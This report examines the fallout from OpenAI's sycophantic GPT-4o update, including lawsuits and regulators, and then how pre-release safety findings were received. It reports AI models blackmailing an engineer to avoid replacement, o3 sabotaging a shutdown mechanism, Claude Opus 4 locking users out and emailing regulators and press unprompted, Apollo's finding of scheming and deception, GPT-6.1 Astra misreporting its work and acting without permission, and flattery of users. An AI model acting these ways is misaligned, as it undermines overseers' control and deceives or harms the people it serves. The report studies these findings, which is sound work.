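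The studies don't show that people demanded GPT-4o back because it flattered them. Neither has a category that separates being flattered from being understood, and a model can be warm and remember how someone likes to work while still criticizing what they write. Both researchers also searched for the campaign's hashtag, so they would have left out most people who were glad to see GPT-4o go. The accounts in Wu's collection amount to fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users that autumn, though many more people may have missed the model without posting about it.

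After the protest, though, OpenAI risked embarrassment for fixing sycophancy as well as for leaving it in place. In April users had mocked a model that flattered them, and in August a different group protested when the company took away a model that was also known to flatter. Not everyone at OpenAI was happy with the compromise. In November a member of its technical staff, who posts under the name roon, called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. Roon later deleted the post, which Wu quotes.

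### Warmer models and the "Code Orange"

OpenAI began adjusting GPT-5 almost immediately. On August 13 Altman wrote that the company was working to make the model's personality "feel warmer". In mid-October he said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", which Hill and Valentino-DeVries took to mean ChatGPT could be a friend again. Users could now pick a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

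One of the remedies OpenAI proposed after the rollback was letting people choose the model's personality. This needn't make a model sycophantic, since a friendly model can still disagree politely. But a company that offers warmth because users miss it has to keep measuring whether the model is becoming less honest, especially when it also wants those users to come back more often.

That same October, Turley sent all employees what he called a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

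OpenAI could try to reach a growth target without flattering people, through better search or faster answers. The company had also updated the model that month to respond more safely to people in distress. Still, the resemblance to April is uncomfortable. HH had won its trial partly because people came back to it daily, and OpenAI was again asking its staff to bring people back daily. This time, it had a measure of sycophancy to weigh against the usage figures. Whether a bad sycophancy result would have stopped a popular update depends on the first of the May commitments, which is the hardest for outsiders to check.

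OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on February 13, this time giving users about two weeks' notice. The company said that most people had already moved to GPT-5.2. The protest still peaked in volume around the retirement, and Wu found that it stayed high for some time before fading. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default, and was retired more than nine months after the rollback.

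## How have courts and governments used the admission?

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but people were still suing over it that autumn. The state of Florida and lawyers for several of these people have quoted OpenAI's first postmortem as evidence about GPT-4o in general, although OpenAI was describing a single update that lasted about five days.

### One quotation in four complaints

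A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit. It contains the plaintiff's allegations, which the plaintiff still has to prove.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their law firm, Edelson, argues in the *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to flatter users "even in moments of crisis". To support this, the firm quotes OpenAI's admission that it "did not fully account for" how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and that GPT-4o therefore "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

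Those words come from the April 29 post and appear in at least three more complaints. Kristie Carrier, a Canadian whose 24-year-old daughter Alice died by suicide in July 2025, sued on June 11, 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* on her behalf introduces the quotation with "later admitted", as does its *Complaint* for Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, quotes the part about disingenuous responses.

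The paragraph around the quotation is almost the same in the Raine, Carrier and Lines complaints. The later lawyers probably adapted the earlier text, so these are not four independent readings of the post.

All four leave out the beginning of OpenAI's sentence. The company wrote that "in this update, we focused too much on short-term feedback", which limits the admission to the April update. Most of the events in the lawsuits happened at other times.

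| Case | Main events | Timing relative to the April update | What the quotation supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Conversations from September 2024; death on April 11, 2025 | Ended 13 days before the rollout | Sycophancy was a design choice |
| Lines | Delusions and a suicide attempt, February and March 2025 | About four weeks before the rollout | Sycophancy was a design choice |
| Carrier | Conversations from 2023; death on July 2, 2025 | Conversations before and after; death nine weeks after the rollback | Sycophancy was a design choice |
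| Florida | Harm to many users over several years | Mostly not tied to the update | OpenAI knew of the danger |

The Carrier case matches the update most closely, but still only loosely. Tech Justice Law writes that GPT-4o had taken on a "servile tone" by the end of April. But the example it gives, in which the model sided with Alice against her girlfriend's mother, is from April 21, three days before the rollout began.

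The plaintiffs can reasonably reply that GPT-4o's sycophancy didn't begin or end with that update. According to the New York Times, the late-March version was sycophantic too. Adam Raine was presumably using that version in his last two weeks, but Lines had been in crisis for weeks before that version came out. The plaintiffs need evidence from outside the post to cover the other versions, because OpenAI didn't discuss them there.

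### What the quotation can prove

The three kinds of claims in these suits require different evidence. For a design-defect claim under strict liability, the plaintiff has to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The maker can lose such a claim no matter how careful it was. A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company should have told users about a danger it knew of or could have known of.

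The quotation supports a claim of product defect, because a company that calls its product's answers disingenuous can hardly argue that users expected them. It supports a negligence claim even more strongly, because "did not fully account for" comes close to describing carelessness.

The admission is poor evidence of intent, though the plaintiffs' lawyers mainly use it that way. In both the Carrier and Lines complaints, the sentence just before the quotation is "OpenAI knew exactly what it was doing." But the quotation describes a failure to account for something, which would mean OpenAI didn't do it on purpose. The Florida complaint calls sycophancy a "feature" that OpenAI designed to manipulate users, whereas OpenAI had described it as a mistake. The difference could be worth a lot of money, because California allows punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim,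 only for malice, oppression or fraud. The plaintiffs allege "conscious disregard" for users' safety, but OpenAI's lawyers could present the same post to a jury as evidence of an honest error.

For failure-to-warn claims, the post's date matters most. OpenAI published it after Adam Raine's death and Lines's suicide attempt, so it can't show by itself what the company knew when they were using ChatGPT. Alice Carrier was still using ChatGPT two months after the post. By then OpenAI had also published its May 2 post, which warned about mental health and people's reliance on ChatGPT for personal advice. Those warnings are fairly direct evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk while she was using ChatGPT.

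Yet none of the four complaints quotes the May 2 post in its passages on sycophancy. In that post, OpenAI made the more damaging admissions that it had no launch test for sycophancy and had overruled its testers. The lawyers may have avoided the post because it is plainly about one update. They may also have reused a paragraph that another firm had written for the case of a boy who died before either post was published.

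### What the plaintiffs had from other sources

These lawsuits would look much the same if OpenAI had never published either postmortem, because their main evidence is the chat logs, which families found on the users' devices or accounts. Edelson alleges that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for signs of danger, flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. Tech Justice Law counts about 41 times that Alice Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts.

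The Raines' central argument is about OpenAI's written rules. Until May 2024, according to Edelson, the company's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content about self-harm. The first Model Spec, published five days before the launch of GPT-4o, told it to offer support and crisis resources but not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care. The lawyers found these changes by comparing public documents.

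Much of the rest is about the original launch in May 2024. The plaintiffs allege that Altman brought it forward to beat a Google announcement by one day, and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week. They rely on press reports and former employees for this. The Carrier and Lines complaints add testimony from the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Altman, in which former board members and executives questioned Altman's honesty. OpenAI's postmortems don't discuss the 2024 launch, but some coverage conflates it with the 2025 update. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) describes the 2024 testing under a heading about the launch "That OpenAI Admits It Got Wrong", then quotes the admission about the 2025 update.

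Some of OpenAI's other disclosures have been more useful to plaintiffs than the postmortems. On the day the Raines sued, the company wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Edelson calls this proof that OpenAI knew of the flaw and hid it, although OpenAI said only that it had learned this "over time" and gave no date. But elsewhere in the same complaint, the firm calls the explanation a distraction from the change in the rules.

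The Raines' lawyers also use a figure from the GPT-5 system card. GPT-4o had scored 100% on a single-prompt test of requests for self-harm instructions, but it scored 73.5% on conversations with several turns. The lawyers argue that the older, single-prompt method had produced an "illusion of perfect safety scores". OpenAI had published the lower figure as part of a harder and more realistic test, the kind of improvement its critics had been asking for.

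The Lines complaint also uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Tech Justice Law converts this to about 800,000 people a week, based on 800 million users, but 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000.

A public admission is most useful early in a case. In their complaint, Florida's lawyers allege OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief". Plaintiffs don't yet have the company's internal records, so its posts are among the few things they can assert with confidence. Each side later has to hand over relevant documents in discovery. If the plaintiffs obtain the launch notes, test scores and staff messages from April 2025, they will need OpenAI's summary of them less.

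### Admissions and later fixes as evidence

American courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement someone made outside court that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. But they make an exception for the opposing party's own statements. In California, section 1220 of the Evidence Code lets a plaintiff use a defendant's statement against it, even if the statement isn't a confession. A post on a company's official website clearly qualifies.

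The admission must be relevant, and a judge can exclude it if it would mislead the jury much more than it would help. OpenAI could argue for exclusion on these grounds in the Raine and Lines cases, where the update came after the harm. California also lets a party answer a partial quotation with the rest of the document on the same subject. If a plaintiff's lawyer reads out the line about disingenuous responses, OpenAI's lawyer can read out the words "in this update" to show that the admission was about that update.

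The law protects a defendant's repairs more than its statements. If a customer falls on a broken step and the shop replaces it the next day, section 1151 of the code bars the customer from using the replacement to prove that the shop was negligent. Otherwise, owners might leave a step broken for fear of looking guilty. The rule covers only what a defendant does after the event, and a plaintiff may still mention the repair for another purpose, such as showing that a repair was possible.

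California's Supreme Court limited this protection in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The plaintiff blamed an accident on his vehicle's aluminium gearbox, and the court let the jury hear that the manufacturer had later switched to malleable iron. The court reasoned that Section 1151 bars such evidence as proof of negligence or "culpable conduct", neither of which strict liability requires. It also thought a mass manufacturer would improve its product anyway, because leaving it unsafe would lead to more accidents and lawsuits and harm its reputation. In 1984 the court applied the same approach to warnings that a manufacturer adds later. The federal rule is stricter, and since 1997 it has expressly barred the use of later fixes to prove a product defect or the need for a warning.

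In a California court, the Raines could use OpenAI's later safety improvements to support their design-defect claim but not their negligence claim. The judge would have to tell the jury to consider the improvements for the first claim and ignore them for the second, which is hard to do. Tech Justice Law is already making a similar argument in Lines's case. ChatGPT declined when Lines asked it to speak as God in October 2025, and his lawyers say this shows that OpenAI "had the tools" to prevent his delusions all along.

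In the Carrier case, by contrast, OpenAI rolled back the update and made its promises before Alice died, so they aren't later fixes. Her mother's lawyers could use the rollback and promises to show what the company already knew, and then ask why it hadn't done more by July.

A postmortem is harder to classify because it mixes an account of what went wrong with a list of repairs. Federal courts have disagreed about whether the rule on later fixes covers that kind of account. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), an appeals court held that the rule didn't cover a manufacturer's analysis after an accident. In *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), another court treated a police force's internal investigation as part of the remedy and kept it from the jury. Neither decision binds California's state courts, and both concerned internal documents rather than something the defendant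 chose to publish.

A company that wants to keep an analysis private can have its lawyers direct the inquiry, since communications with lawyers are usually privileged. OpenAI gave up that option for whatever it put in its posts. The law therefore gives developers some reason to fix a fault without explaining it publicly. But privilege covers what people told their lawyers, not the underlying facts, so the plaintiffs can still ask the testers what they thought of the April model.

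California also no longer lets developers escape liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The Carrier and Lines complaints both cite this rule, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. OpenAI's account of reward signals might have helped plaintiffs rebut that argument, but under this rule they don't need it for that.

### OpenAI's answer and the rulings so far

OpenAI has defended itself mainly on the facts of each case. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (November 2025), it expressed sympathy for the family of Adam Raine but said the original complaint had quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It told the court what it called difficult facts about Adam's mental health and circumstances, and filed the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The post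 doesn't mention sycophancy or the April update.

The company called the Carrier case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, IBTimes UK reported. In response to Florida, it said that ChatGPT was no substitute for medical or mental health care and that it had kept strengthening the chatbot's responses with experts' help. It has been more combative in a woman's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The parties in many of these cases are likely to dispute what the company knew, so plaintiffs look for admissions about it.

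Most of the known rulings are procedural. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate a group of the California suits and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). MLex counted 12 suits, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 and noted that one plaintiffs' lawyer had objected. Coordination lets one judge settle questions the cases share, such as which documents OpenAI must produce, but it doesn't decide who is right.

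By June, there were at least 18 related cases, according to Carrier's lawyers. On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Judges have made at least two other decisions against OpenAI. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered it to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing in May, after his former girlfriend said ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). OpenAI also failed to stop a federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His mother's estate is suing separately in state court, and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the estate's case has joined the coordinated group.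 None of these rulings decides whether GPT-4o was defective or whether a jury may read either postmortem.

### The Georgetown brief

Georgetown Law made the most thorough use of the posts in its brief on the episode, published on July 30, 2025, before any of these lawsuits. It published the brief partly to help law enforcers catch up. Four former senior technologists from the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Department of Justice wrote it.

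They approached the episode much as a consumer-protection agency would. Such an agency can act against a company for deceiving customers if what the company says about its product doesn't match what it does. The agency usually has to investigate to find out what the company did, but OpenAI had disclosed much of that itself. They compared its promises of "rigorous measurement" and "proactive risk mitigation" with its May 2 admission that it had not tested for sycophancy before launch. They also quoted OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in which the company claimed to "build for safety at every step". OpenAI had published that version nine days before the rollout began.

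The comparison is fair but would be hard to turn into a legal case. The Model Spec states aims but doesn't promise that the models will always meet them. Courts often treat broad claims such as safety "at every step" as puffery, meaning sales talk too vague to rely on. The brief also lists departures from OpenAI's safety teams and reports of shorter safety testing in the months before April, but offers no evidence that either caused the failure. Those teams worked mostly on dangerous capabilities and the control of future systems, and might never have looked at flattery.

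The authors' open questions may prove more useful than their accusations. They asked:

- what OpenAI's internal research and messages showed about sycophancy before April 25
- who approved the update
- how it scored on the company's own measures, and what score it needed for release
- what exactly OpenAI changed afterwards, and how it checked that the changes worked
- how it told users that they had been talking to a model that could reinforce negative emotions

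A lawyer could put most of this list into a demand for documents almost unchanged. Nobody could have asked such specific questions from OpenAI's first post alone, because it didn't mention the testers or the missing evaluation.

### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, IBTimes UK reported, and it is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Its case is partly the kind the Georgetown authors had in mind, because it alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. The Florida Attorney General supports this claim mainly with advertisements, outside studies and accounts of violence and suicide. The 83-page complaint quotes only one sentence from the postmortems, in a passage about what OpenAI and Altman knew. It attributes the fault described in that sentence to the GPT-4o that Adam Raine and four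 others used, without distinguishing between versions of the model.

Other officials have addressed the subject without relying on the posts. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, but the order concerned children and teenagers, not the April update. That December, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other developers about sycophantic and delusional answers. Among other things, they wanted companies to notify users exposed to harmful answers, much as companies already do after a data breach. OpenAI had told the public about the rollback, but it did not mention in either postmortem contacting the people whom the withdrawn model had encouraged to stop their medication or trust their delusions.

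## How were bad findings from pre-release tests received?

OpenAI's postmortems explained a fault that ChatGPT's users had already seen. AI companies also report bad behaviour seen only in tests, which outsiders might otherwise never hear about. In May 2025, Anthropic's report of such behaviour in Claude Opus 4 led to alarming headlines and angry replies from developers, though the company's sales kept growing fast. Its report on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 set off an argument about hacking and open models. The press reacted much more calmly that September, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become less honest.

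### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail scenario

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, 20 days after OpenAI's second postmortem. The release included a system card, a report of about 120 pages on the model's tests, risks and known faults. In one group of tests, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to fictional emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

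Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer dropped the plan. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails described the new model as more capable but sharing Opus 4's values, and more often when they implied that its values differed. Earlier Claude models also used blackmail, but less often.

The 84% applies only to this scenario, in which Anthropic deliberately left the model two choices, to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, Opus 4 strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic also reported that such behaviour was hard to provoke and did not seem to affect the model in more ordinary situations. Still, in this scenario Opus 4 usually rejected the harmless option of accepting replacement.

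Apollo Research, an outside group that Anthropic hired to test an early version of the model, gave the harshest assessment in the card. It found that this version schemed and deceived so often that Anthropic shouldn't use it even inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which it later reduced. In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and in none did it give the model the kind of instructions an ordinary assistant gets. But Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the finished model, and based its belief that Opus 4 now behaved much like other models on different tests.

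The card also included pre-launch sycophancy tests, which OpenAI had just admitted it lacked. Anthropic used the methods of Sharma and colleagues and found Opus 4 about as sycophantic as earlier Claude models. The model was slightly too willing to abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, and it gave warmer feedback on work the user claimed to have written.

### The whistleblowing behaviour

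Another finding angered developers more. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 in scenarios where the user was doing something seriously wrong, the model could run commands on a computer, and its instructions included a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". Under those conditions, it often locked users out of systems or emailed evidence to journalists and law enforcement. In one run at a fictional drug company, it found a plan to falsify safety data from a drug trial and emailed regulators, copying in a news organisation, before the user could intervene.

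Anthropic saw similar but somewhat milder actions with subtler instructions. It thought whistleblowing was perhaps appropriate in principle, but warned that the model could act wrongly if its information was incomplete or misleading, and advised users to be careful with such instructions. The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also shown this tendency. In 414 simulated conversations, an automated check found 58 cases of Opus 4 taking surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested, compared with 45 for Sonnet 3.7.

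On launch day, Anthropic alignment researcher Sam Bowman summarised the finding on X. He wrote that if the model "thinks you’re doing something egregiously immoral", it would contact the press or regulators, try to lock the user out, or do all of these. He mentioned the model's tools but not the unusual instructions.

VentureBeat collected the replies. Austin Allred, a co-founder of the training company Gauntlet AI, asked Anthropic's staff, "HAVE YOU LOST YOUR MINDS?" Ben Hyak of Raindrop AI, which monitors AI products, called the behaviour "just straight up illegal" and wrote, "i will never give this model access to my computer". Casper Hansen, who works on language technology, said the statements made one "root a bit more" for OpenAI, which had withdrawn its sycophantic update less than a month earlier. A co-founder of the AI group Nous Research, who posts as Teknium, asked why anyone would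 use such a tool if models commonly mistake a spicy mayonnaise recipe for something dangerous.

Bowman deleted the post, saying people were taking it out of context, and wrote that the behaviour was "not possible in normal usage". That was probably too reassuring, because Bowman had called the necessary instructions "unusual but not super exotic" in a revised version, and Anthropic would hardly have warned customers about something they could never encounter. VentureBeat had overstated the behaviour by calling the whistleblowing a "feature", which it later corrected because Anthropic had not designed the model to do it.

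The backlash was therefore partly a misunderstanding and partly a reasonable reaction to a product that had just gone on sale. Anthropic had seen the behaviour only in tests, but the released model could still behave this way if a customer wrote the wrong instructions. Developers who let a model run commands on their computers would have objected if they had discovered this themselves. By disclosing it, Anthropic warned them before it happened to anyone, but also took the blame immediately.

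### Headlines and defenders

The day after the launch, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the blackmail and Apollo's advice, and said that the emails were fictional and that Apollo had tested an early version. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* was more misleading, at least in its headline. It gave the 84% figure without the conditions, then quoted Apollo's finding that the model deceived more than any other it had studied, without mentioning that the finding was about an earlier version.

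Other coverage was more favorable to Anthropic. Fortune (2025) called the blackmail test "fictional and highly contrived" and noted that the company, unlike some of its rivals, had published a full safety report at launch.

Anthropic's leaders did not disown the findings. Jan Leike, who led its safety efforts, told Axios that the behaviour showed why testing was needed and that, after fixes to the model, "we ended up in a really good spot". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that testing would not be enough once models could threaten humanity, but that models had not yet reached that point.

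The card contained one admission similar to those in OpenAI's postmortems. Early versions of Opus 4 would readily plan terrorist attacks when prompted, and Anthropic's fixes included restoring training data it had accidentally left out. Neither Axios nor VentureBeat mentioned this ordinary mistake, although it bears more directly on the company's competence than the invented affair does.

The fullest defence of the disclosure came from Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. Goldman called the findings "transparent", while others had called them "scary" and "crazy". Goldman feared that the backlash against Anthropic would lead other companies to disclose less, and noted that some were already disclosing little. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model, and Google had published its card for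 Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Both cases came before the backlash, so it can't have caused them.

Goldman also quoted Nathan Lambert on why people who follow AI closely need information about new models. In context, the quote reads as support for Anthropic's disclosure, but Lambert was writing about OpenAI. It comes from *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects, in which he complained that OpenAI's release notes said too little about the April GPT-4o update, which the company soon had to withdraw.

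In Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025), Lambert assessed Opus 4 as a product. Lambert thought that Claude's honesty could be "a very big deal" for Anthropic while GPT-4o and other chatbots were becoming more sycophantic, and that business customers valued honesty and safety. Lambert saw a downside in the possibility of Claude reporting rule-breaking to the authorities, one of the behaviours Anthropic had disclosed, but didn't address whether the company should have disclosed them.

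Willison seemed more amused than alarmed. He wrote that Opus 4 would blow the whistle "if you tell it to 'take initiative' and then behave atrociously". His summary is about as short as Bowman's, but it includes the condition that Bowman's first post left out.

Even if a company keeps quiet about its tests, outsiders may publish bad news about its models. The weekend after the launch of Opus 4, according to Goldman, the group Palisade Research announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in tests despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. OpenAI had opened a web page about its safety evaluations only days before, and now shared the attention with Palisade's finding.

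In a later study, Anthropic's researchers ran a similar scenario on models from several companies and found that Claude was not the only one to resort to blackmail. Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* gives the blackmail rates as 96% for both Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic had attracted the first headlines because it had looked for the behaviour and published what it found. Readers could learn little from those headlines about whether Claude was worse than its competitors.

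### The clip of February 2026

The findings became news again nine months after the launch. Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, had described the company's tests the year before at the Sydney Dialogue, a conference on security and technology. She said Claude could have "extreme reactions" if told it would be shut down, and could blackmail the engineer responsible. When the host asked whether it had also been ready to kill someone, McGregor said yes and called this a massive concern.

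In February 2026 the campaign group ControlAI posted a video of the exchange on X, where it got 3.7 million views, according to Green. One widely followed account labelled it "BREAKING". NDTV's *Anthropic's AI model Claude threatened blackmail and murder under shutdown pressure* (2026) called McGregor's remarks a "bombshell", but also reported her saying that Anthropic had already published the research. The clip showed an executive confirming the most frightening part aloud, with little of the context from the written reports, and contained no new findings.

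Green blamed Anthropic for being too quiet. The company had put the results in a long technical document that few customers would read, and Green compared this unfavourably with a car recall, in which the manufacturer writes to every owner in plain language. The comparison works better for the whistleblowing than for the blackmail. A recall concerns a fault that owners might encounter while driving, whereas the blackmail arose in a scenario built to produce it. The findings were also hardly hidden, since Axios put them in a headline within a day. Green's complaint shows that a developer can be criticised for both brief and detailed disclosure. In May 2025 people attacked Anthropic for a short, blunt summary on X, and nine months later it faced criticism for relying on a careful, qualified document.

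Anthropic may have wanted some of the attention. Willison (2026) reposted a remark that an anonymous member of its alignment team had made to the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus. The team member said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". This person may not speak for everyone who worked on the tests, but at least one person involved had hoped for a strong reaction. That makes it harder to treat every alarming headline as an unwanted result of candour, and it gives some support to people who suspect Anthropic of dramatising its findings.

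The story was still making headlines in May 2026, a year after the original card, when Anthropic explained where it thought the behaviour had come from. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) retold the whole scenario, including the affair.

### Customers and investors

None of this seems to have hurt Anthropic's business. Its annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, grew quickly both before and after the disclosure.

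| Date | Annualised revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | nearly $1 billion | Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualized revenue on business demand for AI* (2025) |
| End of March 2025 | $2 billion | Reuters |
| End of May 2025 | $3 billion | Reuters |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | Anthropic |

The company released Opus 4 on May 22, so the first three figures mostly predate the backlash. Annualised revenue rose by about $500 million a month in April and May, and by at least $670 million a month over the next three months. Monthly percentage growth was about 22% in the first period and at least 19% in the second, so it didn't clearly speed up or slow down.

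Investors weren't deterred either. A funding round early in 2025 valued Anthropic at $61.4 billion, according to Reuters, and another that September valued it at $183 billion. When it announced the second round, Anthropic listed its focus on safety among the reasons for its growth. The company was promoting itself to investors, but the announcement suggests that it still saw its reputation for safety as a selling point.

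The most useful figure is the growth of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model read files, write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. Hyak had sworn never to give Opus 4 this kind of access. Anthropic fully launched the tool that same month and reported in September that use had grown more than tenfold in three months, with revenue running at over $500 million a year. The whistleblowing may have kept some developers away, but evidently many more were not deterred.

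These figures can't show what would have happened without the disclosure. Demand for AI that writes code was growing so fast that it could have hidden a considerable loss of customers. Anthropic also depended less than OpenAI on the general public, who were the most likely to know Claude only from headlines about blackmail. Reuters reported that Claude's web traffic in April 2025 was about 2% of ChatGPT's. A company that sells mainly to businesses may survive a frightening headline more easily than one that sells mainly to consumers.

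Anthropic kept publishing such findings despite the backlash. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes four further kinds of misconduct in simulated tests of models from six developers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to release publicly. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company considered a general release irresponsible because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic instead gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software before other developers built models with similar abilities.

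The main finding here was about the model's capabilities rather than bad behaviour towards its users. A model that is skilled at hacking and follows instructions is dangerous in a different way from one that blackmails its boss. Anthropic had also given up general sales of its most capable model, at least for the time being. That makes the warning harder to dismiss as advertising, although scarcity can also be good advertising.

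Lambert, in *Interconnects*, accepted that the model's stated abilities were "admittedly very strong" but objected to the wave of arguments the announcement had prompted against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Critics feared that an open model as capable as Mythos would arrive before the world's software was ready for it. Lambert thought they were treating too many unknowns as settled. If Lambert was right, some of the harm from Anthropic's disclosure fell on other developers, including those who had published nothing alarming about their own models.

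Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use on June 9. The strongest candidate for an official penalty came three days later, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

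Some people sympathetic to Anthropic suspected that its loud warnings about hacking had helped bring about the withdrawal. They could be right, since officials who had heard for two months that a model was dangerous might be quicker to act against it. But the reported trigger was a jailbreak, and the order came within days of Fable 5's release and more than nine weeks after the Mythos card. According to Lawfare, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, so its concern wasn't confined to the company that had published the most dramatic warning. Without evidence that officials acted because of the card, the withdrawal should not count as a punishment for candour.

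If Anthropic suffered any commercial damage, it was not enough to stop the company from preparing to go public. In November 2026, Willison reported that Anthropic had begun pitching investors ahead of its initial public offering.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision, drawing at least partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Pearl (2026) summarised the Journal's account for the technology site Gizmodo in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*.

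OpenAI had made progress on laziness, where a model gives up on a task or does only part of it. But GPT-6.1 Astra had become less truthful with users about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and getting it to persist through obstacles. Training a model to finish more of its work can apparently also teach it to overstep those limits or falsely claim that it finished.

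Pearl took this calmly. According to the subheading, the model hadn't become "a diabolical hacker" and had "mostly just screwed up". Pearl acknowledged that the faults could be catastrophic for people who let a model operate their computers, but concluded that the model was "a faulty product, so OpenAI, to its credit, didn’t ship it". The Otago Daily Times' headline, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), was equally plain.

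Gizmodo's coverage of OpenAI was more favorable than PC Gamer's coverage of Anthropic in May 2025, although the models had similar faults. Apollo had found an early version of Opus 4 deceptive, and the whistleblowing was an extreme case of a model acting without permission. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had declined to release the version Apollo warned about. But PC Gamer applied Apollo's judgment to the model on sale, while Gizmodo credited OpenAI for withholding its model.

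It is unclear from the coverage how much of the difference came from the decision to cancel. The public account of GPT-6.1 Astra described a software product that overstated its work, without an affair, a threatened engineer or a percentage for a headline. Pearl also wrote after months of stories about unreleased models escaping their test environments, which made a model that was only dishonest look mild. Two reports are also a small sample, and OpenAI's critics may have been harsher elsewhere.

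OpenAI missed an October launch because of the cancellation, but it published the GPT-6.2 system card in November. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to hold back models for faults such as deception, and this time it could announce the problem and the remedy together. When Anthropic announced the whistleblowing, customers could start using the model the same day, and Anthropic could offer them only a warning about how to write their instructions.

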